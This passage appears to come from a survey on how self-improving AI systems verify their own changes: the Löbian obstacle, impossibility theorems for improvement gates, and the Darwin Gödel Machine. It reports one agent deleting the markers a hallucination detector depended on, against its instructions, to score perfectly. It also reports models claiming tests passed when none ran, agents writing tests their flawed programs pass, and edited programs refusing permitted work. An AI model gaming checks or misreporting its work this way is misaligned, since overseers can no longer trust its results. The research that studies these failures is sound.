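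**Stronger theories for earlier versions.** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a sequence of theories in which T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ adds the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. This allows only seven rewrites, each to a weaker theory. Starting from a later theory in the sequence allows more rewrites, but the number is still fixed in advance.

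**Trust limited to one form of statement.** Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory trusts the next, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every number n, a certain check succeeds", where a program can carry out each check. Safety properties with such a check fit this form. For example, "up to time n, the robot has not run flat outside A" fits if a computer can simulate the environment, but "the button eventually gets pressed" does not. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to total reward, provided that later rewards count for less and a program can compute all the quantities involved.

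*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces "provable" with a predicate for what an agent may assert. For self-modification, it suggests letting the successor think but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. The drawback is that some of the program stays fixed, while Schmidhuber wanted every part of the software to be open to improvement.

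*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents with weaker self-knowledge, which don't always know whether they know something. This blocks step 2 of the proof above, where the proof of L is checked within T. However, every standard theory strong enough to describe its own proofs allows this check, so the remedy suits agents whose beliefs are not simply the theorems of such a theory.

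*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this, and that the belief extends to other agents' proofs. This works well for a proof the agent can inspect, but to approve a successor, the agent needs a premise that covers proofs nobody has found yet. If it adds the premise "whatever T₀ proves is true", it is in effect reasoning in the stronger theory T₁, and it still has no premise that lets it trust a successor that reasons in T₁.

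**Probabilities instead of proofs.** *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. However, using probabilities does not by itself remove the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, suffers from it in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

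Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem, and these proposals still give up something in return for trust. MIRI also considers it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but it studies such proofs because they seemed the best available model of reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms.

### No gate accepts exactly the real improvements

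Löb's theorem limits gates that rely on proofs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, derive a limit for every automatic gate, including one that uses tests or a language model as reviewer. They score a program p in a very simple way:

J(p) = 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and J(p) = 0 otherwise

A program q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). The gate V receives both programs and must always halt with a decision. It is sound if every change it accepts is an improvement, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Theorem 1 states that no gate is both, and the proof constructs a program that is bad if accepted and good if rejected:

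1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.
3. The gate always halts, so q always halts too.
4. If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0. The change is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound.
5. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1. The change is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

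The program q needs access to its own code to run the gate on that code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result about computable functions, guarantees that such a program exists for every gate.

The proof also works if the simple score is replaced by any other score that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, as long as one achievable behaviour scores higher than another. The expected reward from interacting with an environment is one such score.

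Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. Their Theorem 2 goes further by covering a searcher that receives a list of proposals and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Suppose the first program on the list outputs 0 if the searcher returns it and 1 if not, and every other entry is a copy of p. If the searcher returns the first program, it has chosen one that is no improvement, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

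### What a sound gate has to give up

These theorems do not rule out self-improvement or a sound gate, meaning one that never accepts a bad change. A gate that rejects every change is sound. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only when given a proof, in a theory that proves only true statements, that the change is an improvement. The Gödel machine has such a gate if its axioms are true.

Such a gate necessarily misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every change that a theory proves to be an improvement by generating all possible proofs, but no program can list all the true improvements, because it would have to identify every program p with J(p) = 0, including those that run forever. If the list of provable improvements lacked only finitely many entries, adding them would produce the complete list, which is impossible.

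Even when a proof exists, it may be hard to find. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with statistical evidence, because proofs are difficult to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data.

A gate can be both sound and complete if it restricts what a change may contain. Suppose the delivery robot may only replace its table of actions with another table for the same 84 game positions. The gate can work out every outcome that either table could lead to in the model, and accept exactly the changes that improve the result. A table can't run the gate inside itself, so the troublesome program q is not among the candidates. Whether an accepted change is an improvement in practice still depends on the accuracy of the model of the door.

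### Random, hidden and changing gates

A gate cannot defeat q by flipping coins, even if it may give the wrong answer with a probability of up to 1/3. Moser and colleagues show that a program could try every sequence of coin flips (1,024 sequences for a gate that flips ten coins), calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if it is at least 1/2. This program would be sound, complete and deterministic, which contradicts Theorem 1.

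Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to write q, but q still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions or from a reviewer's comments. If the gate remembers earlier proposals and changes its behaviour, for each state of its memory there is some program on which it fails.

The theorems cover only procedures that a computer can carry out by itself. They therefore do not apply to a gate that consults a person, although the person could still decide incorrectly.

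### Time limits and a finite list of proposals

The guarantees hold again if the gate scores programs only on what they do within a fixed time. Let the bounded score J_T(p) be 1 if program p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. In Theorem 3, a searcher receives a finite number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. It runs the current program and every proposal for at most T steps each, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. With T at one million and 100 proposals, this takes at most 101 million steps, plus the time to generate the proposals. Any program the searcher returns improves the bounded score, and the searcher always finds an improvement if there is one among the proposals generated in time.

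The program q no longer causes a contradiction. The searcher may have to run many programs for T steps each, so it takes longer than T steps itself. A program that runs the whole searcher inside itself can't finish within T steps, so its bounded score is 0. Rejecting it is then correct by the bounded score, even if the program would eventually output 1.

Moser and colleagues formalised Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They did not formalise their results on random gates or repeated updates.

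### Updates that raise the bounded score and lower the true one

A gate that is right about the bounded score at every update can still make the system steadily worse. Moser and colleagues demonstrate this with a set of tasks. The bounded score counts the tasks a program gets right within the time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it gets right, however long it takes. Each update makes one slow, correct answer fast and makes another slow, correct answer wrong. For ten tasks, the scores change as follows:

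| Updates accepted | Right within the limit (bounded score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each raises the bounded score by 1. It can't distinguish a slow correct answer from a wrong one, so it can't detect the loss. This can happen without anyone attacking the gate, and none of the programs refers to itself.

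An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, since the original program's slow answers would then count. Moser and colleagues recommend using a fixed limit for routine updates along with these occasional longer evaluations. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of the longer evaluations.

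## Approving changes to a system's own program by tests

The Gödel machine rejects every change it cannot prove to be an improvement. It would reject nearly every change to a program built around a language model, because nobody can prove that an extra search tool or a longer prompt will help. Developers can instead run the changed program on tests and measure how well it does. This approves far more improvements, but it can also approve harmful changes, and a system that rewrites itself may alter what the tests measure.

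### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model itself stays fixed, so any improvement comes from the program around it. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
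2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. A low score only makes the agent less likely to become a parent itself. This helped because the ancestry of the best agent on one benchmark included two drops in score.

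After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, which consists of changes to existing Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%, but still more than doubled. Some shrinkage is normal when a system picks the best of many noisy scores.

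Many of the changes were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of overwriting it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also improved the agent when it used a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

### A perfect score from deleted markers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault. In long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling any tool. It could report that all tests had passed when it had run none.

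To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade changing them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent scored 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented results from the text.

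The agents could not see or edit the scoring function. But it depended on a log that their code produced, so protecting the function was not enough.

### What successors can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how productive its descendants are. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this method addresses a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement.

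In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems, called hyperagents, that can rewrite this procedure too. The table gives median scores on new tasks over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Same, adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
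|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Design rewards for training a robot | 0.060 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on papers because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The difference between the last two columns is not statistically significant. The main benefit is that nobody had to adapt the system to each subject by hand.

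Even here, the agents could not edit the evaluation, and in the main experiments they could not change how the system picked parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Agents that write their own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of the tests as well. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and the tests that judged it. The researchers scored the final programs separately, on versions of the games that the models never saw, with slightly altered controls.

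All 35 programs ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random. GPT-5.5's programs had perfect scores on their own tests in every game:

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program | Score on its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
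| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

Some models never found a good program, and others found one but made it worse with later edits. One DeepSeek program reached 17.6 points in Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its score on its own tests stayed near 1.00 throughout. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because a model that misunderstands the game can write the same misunderstanding into the program and its tests.

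Allowing only stricter tests did not reliably help, and neither did requiring the program to beat a trivial program. In Breakout, four of six models scored lower with each rule than with no rule.

Guo and colleagues then added an outside audit, which plays hidden games with the current program and the proposed one. If the proposed program is clearly worse, the audit rejects it and restores the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change. With the audit, the average Breakout score rose for all six models, though some models' scores varied widely across their three runs. Revealing the audit's scores to the agent never improved the average, and for one model it cut the average from 35.1 to 12.7.

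A smaller comparison with four models gave every method the same number of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the system could reject changes and restore the old program based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the outside audit. The gain therefore came mostly from keeping the old program available and less from hiding the audit. The audit can also be wrong. In one run it approved a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the separate evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8.

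### Test results that are out of date

A test written by somebody else can also mislead if the rules change after the program has passed it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that must check a user's permission before each protected action. The checks cost money, so language models edited the programs to make them cheaper to run.

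One optimisation stores the result of a permission check and repeats the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes. It passed every initial test. After four generations of edits, the researchers introduced a rule that let a user's permission depend on a grant held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant didn't change the token's version, so the optimised program kept running without permission. The original program, which checked every time, remained correct.

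With the new rule, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

The researchers then ran 48 series of edits with existing archive software, including parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the software ranked programs by their old scores, it was still running unsafe programs after 100 edits in 22 of the 48 series, although the archive already contained a correct program in each of those 22. Rerunning the tests before choosing a program reduced that number to zero. However, independently written tests showed that 6 of the 48 chosen programs were still unsafe, so the updated tests also had gaps.

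The delivery robot could fail in the same way. In tests where the door closes for at most one step, a program without the safety margin delivers more and scores higher. If the door later begins to close for two steps at a time, that program will still have the higher stored score, although it is no longer safe.

Detecting a failure also doesn't stop it. Many systems keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails, even when the current program has failed too. In 14 of the cases tested with GPT and Sonnet, the current program and every replacement failed, and the unsafe current program kept running. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14. In general, the system should go back only to a program that passes the current tests, and pause if there is none.

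The original was also a better starting point for repairs. Three weaker models tried to repair 42 failed programs over six generations. When they edited the failed version, 14 remained unsafe, compared with one when they edited the original.

In a separate experiment with 288 series of edits, full testing produced only correct final programs and reduced the resources needed to run them by more than 43% on average. That figure excludes the resources used for testing, which can exceed the savings if a program runs only briefly. The method also needs a correct original program and someone to update the rules and tests. These requirements are easier to meet for permissions than for an agent meant to become generally more capable.

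### Total risk over an endless series of changes

Guo and colleagues prove a limit for single decisions. If good and bad changes produce nearly the same evidence, a gate that uses only this evidence must often accept bad changes or reject good ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) extends the question to endless series of changes, where small risks accumulate as they do over the delivery robot's trips.

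Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change proposed at step n, and tₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

If the first condition holds and no δₙ equals 1, there is some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes at every step violates this condition. The second condition prevents the gate from eventually rejecting almost everything, so a gate that rejects every change violates it.

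Now suppose the gate is a classifier that sees only certain features x of a change. Safe changes have the probability density P₊(x) and unsafe ones P₋(x), and the two overlap. Let ℓ(x) = P₊(x) ÷ P₋(x), and let A be the set of features that the classifier accepts. Then:

δ = ∫_A P₋(x) dx

t = ∫_A P₊(x) dx = ∫_A ℓ(x) P₋(x) dx

Hölder's inequality bounds the integral of a product by the product of two separate integrals. For any α > 1, it gives:

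t ≤ (∫ ℓ(x)^α P₋(x) dx)^(1/α) × (∫_A P₋(x) dx)^(1 − 1/α)

The first factor covers all values of x, so it doesn't depend on the classifier. Call it C, and let β = 1 − 1/α. The second factor is δ^β, so:

t ≤ C × δ^β

A classifier that accepts very few unsafe changes must therefore accept few safe ones. Suppose the features follow two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, C is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. If δₙ = 0.01 ÷ n², the total risk is about 0.016. But tₙ can be at most about 0.126 ÷ n^(4/3), and these upper limits add up to about 0.45. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one proposal on average over an endless run.

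The same argument works for any risk limit of the form c ÷ n^p with p > 1, if C is finite for a large enough α. It does not apply in several situations:

- **The risk falls more slowly.** For δₙ = 1 ÷ (n × (ln n)²), starting at n = 2, the total is finite but the bound no longer forces the sum of tₙ to be finite. The best classifier may then meet both conditions.
- **Safe and unsafe changes don't overlap.** The features may separate them perfectly, or designers may allow only changes from a set already known to be safe.
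- **Changes are discrete.** Scrivens assumes continuous changes, such as small adjustments to a neural network's weights. Edits to program text are discrete, so the theorem does not directly cover the Darwin Gödel Machine.
- **The run is short.** A classifier may be good enough for a hundred changes if some risk is acceptable.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen classifiers on changes to a simulated robot's controller, and none met both conditions. One neural network accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones. A finite experiment cannot establish what happens in an endless run, but a classifier this weak would be of little use even in a short run.

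### Accepting only changes within a safe distance

Scrivens's alternative starts from a controller that has passed a full safety check with some margin m, for example the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle. Let L be an upper limit on how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the controller's parameters. The gate accepts a change only if its size is less than:

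r = m ÷ L

The path then shifts by less than L × r = m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle. For example, if a robot clears a doorframe by 10 cm and each unit of change moves its path by at most 50 cm, every change smaller than 0.2 units is safe, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change.

The theorem does not apply to this gate, even though the gate is also a yes-or-no rule, because the gate uses the new controller's exact parameters instead of a few features. A controller with given parameters is either safe or unsafe in the checked situations, so the sets of safe and unsafe controllers do not overlap. The guarantee holds only in those situations, and only if L is in fact an upper limit.

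### The comparison at a million steps

Scrivens compares the two kinds of gate over a million steps. The best possible classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while the distance-based verifier accepts about 500,000. These changes are not necessarily improvements.

For the classifier, Scrivens allows a total risk of 1, or one in a million per step, and assumes that the means of the safe and unsafe groups are one standard deviation apart. This assumption is generous, because the separation measured in three simulated robots was 0.059 to 0.091. The same formula then gives fewer than two accepted changes.

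The verifier's figure assumes that it accepts half of all safe changes. Reaching that rate in the simulated controller required random changes about 30 times smaller than those in the main classifier tests. The verifier would accept fewer than one in a million changes of the larger size. All the accepted changes lie close to the same starting point, so half a million of them may add up to very little progress. When Scrivens searched for the best controller within the allowed distance, performance improved by 2.95%.

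To go further, the system can run the full safety check on its new controller and measure distances from that controller. Ten such rounds improved a simulated robot arm considerably. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in one run, which left almost no room for further changes. In another run, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 checks. L was an estimate in these tests, so the guarantee depended on the accuracy of that estimate.

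The test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, also relied on an estimate of L, which was 0.168. Scrivens trained 147,456 additional parameters and defined "safe" as a perplexity below 32.6. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The starting model's perplexity was 16.3, so the margin was about 16.3.

The formula gives a safe distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the overall size of the trained parameters. All 50 random changes within that distance were safe, and the gate's effective acceptance rate for safe changes was 35.2%. The perplexity margin barely moved in these 50 cases, so they did not test the gate near its limit. Fifty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. This definition of safety covers very little of what people usually mean by the word, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous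 advice.

### Better search or wider permission

A higher benchmark score can mean that a system finds acceptable solutions more often, or that its gate now accepts solutions to tasks previously out of reach. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by defining a system's native reach as the set of tasks that have an acceptable solution under its default permissions, and its closure frontier as the set that have one under any permissions the system may be given.

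In Lu's example, an agent repairs small logic programs. Each program is a tree of seven operations on eight inputs. Every operation is AND, OR or XOR, and all seven start as AND. The agent must make the program match a target on all 256 possible input combinations, and its permissions determine which operations it may change.

One version of the agent tries candidates in a fixed order. The other receives an input on which its last candidate failed and skips every later candidate that gives the wrong answer for that input.

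| Operations the agent may change | Targets it can match | Average checks, fixed order | Average checks, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest four | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

In the second row, feedback reduces the number of checks about a hundredfold, but the agent can match the same 2,187 targets with or without it. Only the change in permissions raises the number of targets the agent can match, from 81 to 2,187.

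One target outside the original 81 is "the first four inputs are all 1, or the last four are". The final operation is fixed as AND, so both halves of the program would have to output 1 whenever the first four inputs are all 1. The second half would therefore have to output 1 even when its own inputs are all 0. No combination of AND, OR and XOR can do that, so better search cannot solve this task under the old permissions.

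Lu also proves that a new version cannot solve a task outside the old frontier if it accepts only what the old version could accept and, by default, uses only evidence the old version permitted. A better score alone doesn't show whether either condition holds. Lu's definitions also assume that the checker accepts only correct solutions, an assumption that failed when the coding agent deleted its markers.

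A faster planner would let the delivery robot find the same safe strategies sooner, and the existing shield could still check the robot's actions. A motor for opening the door would make new deliveries possible but would also add an action that the robot's model and shield don't cover.
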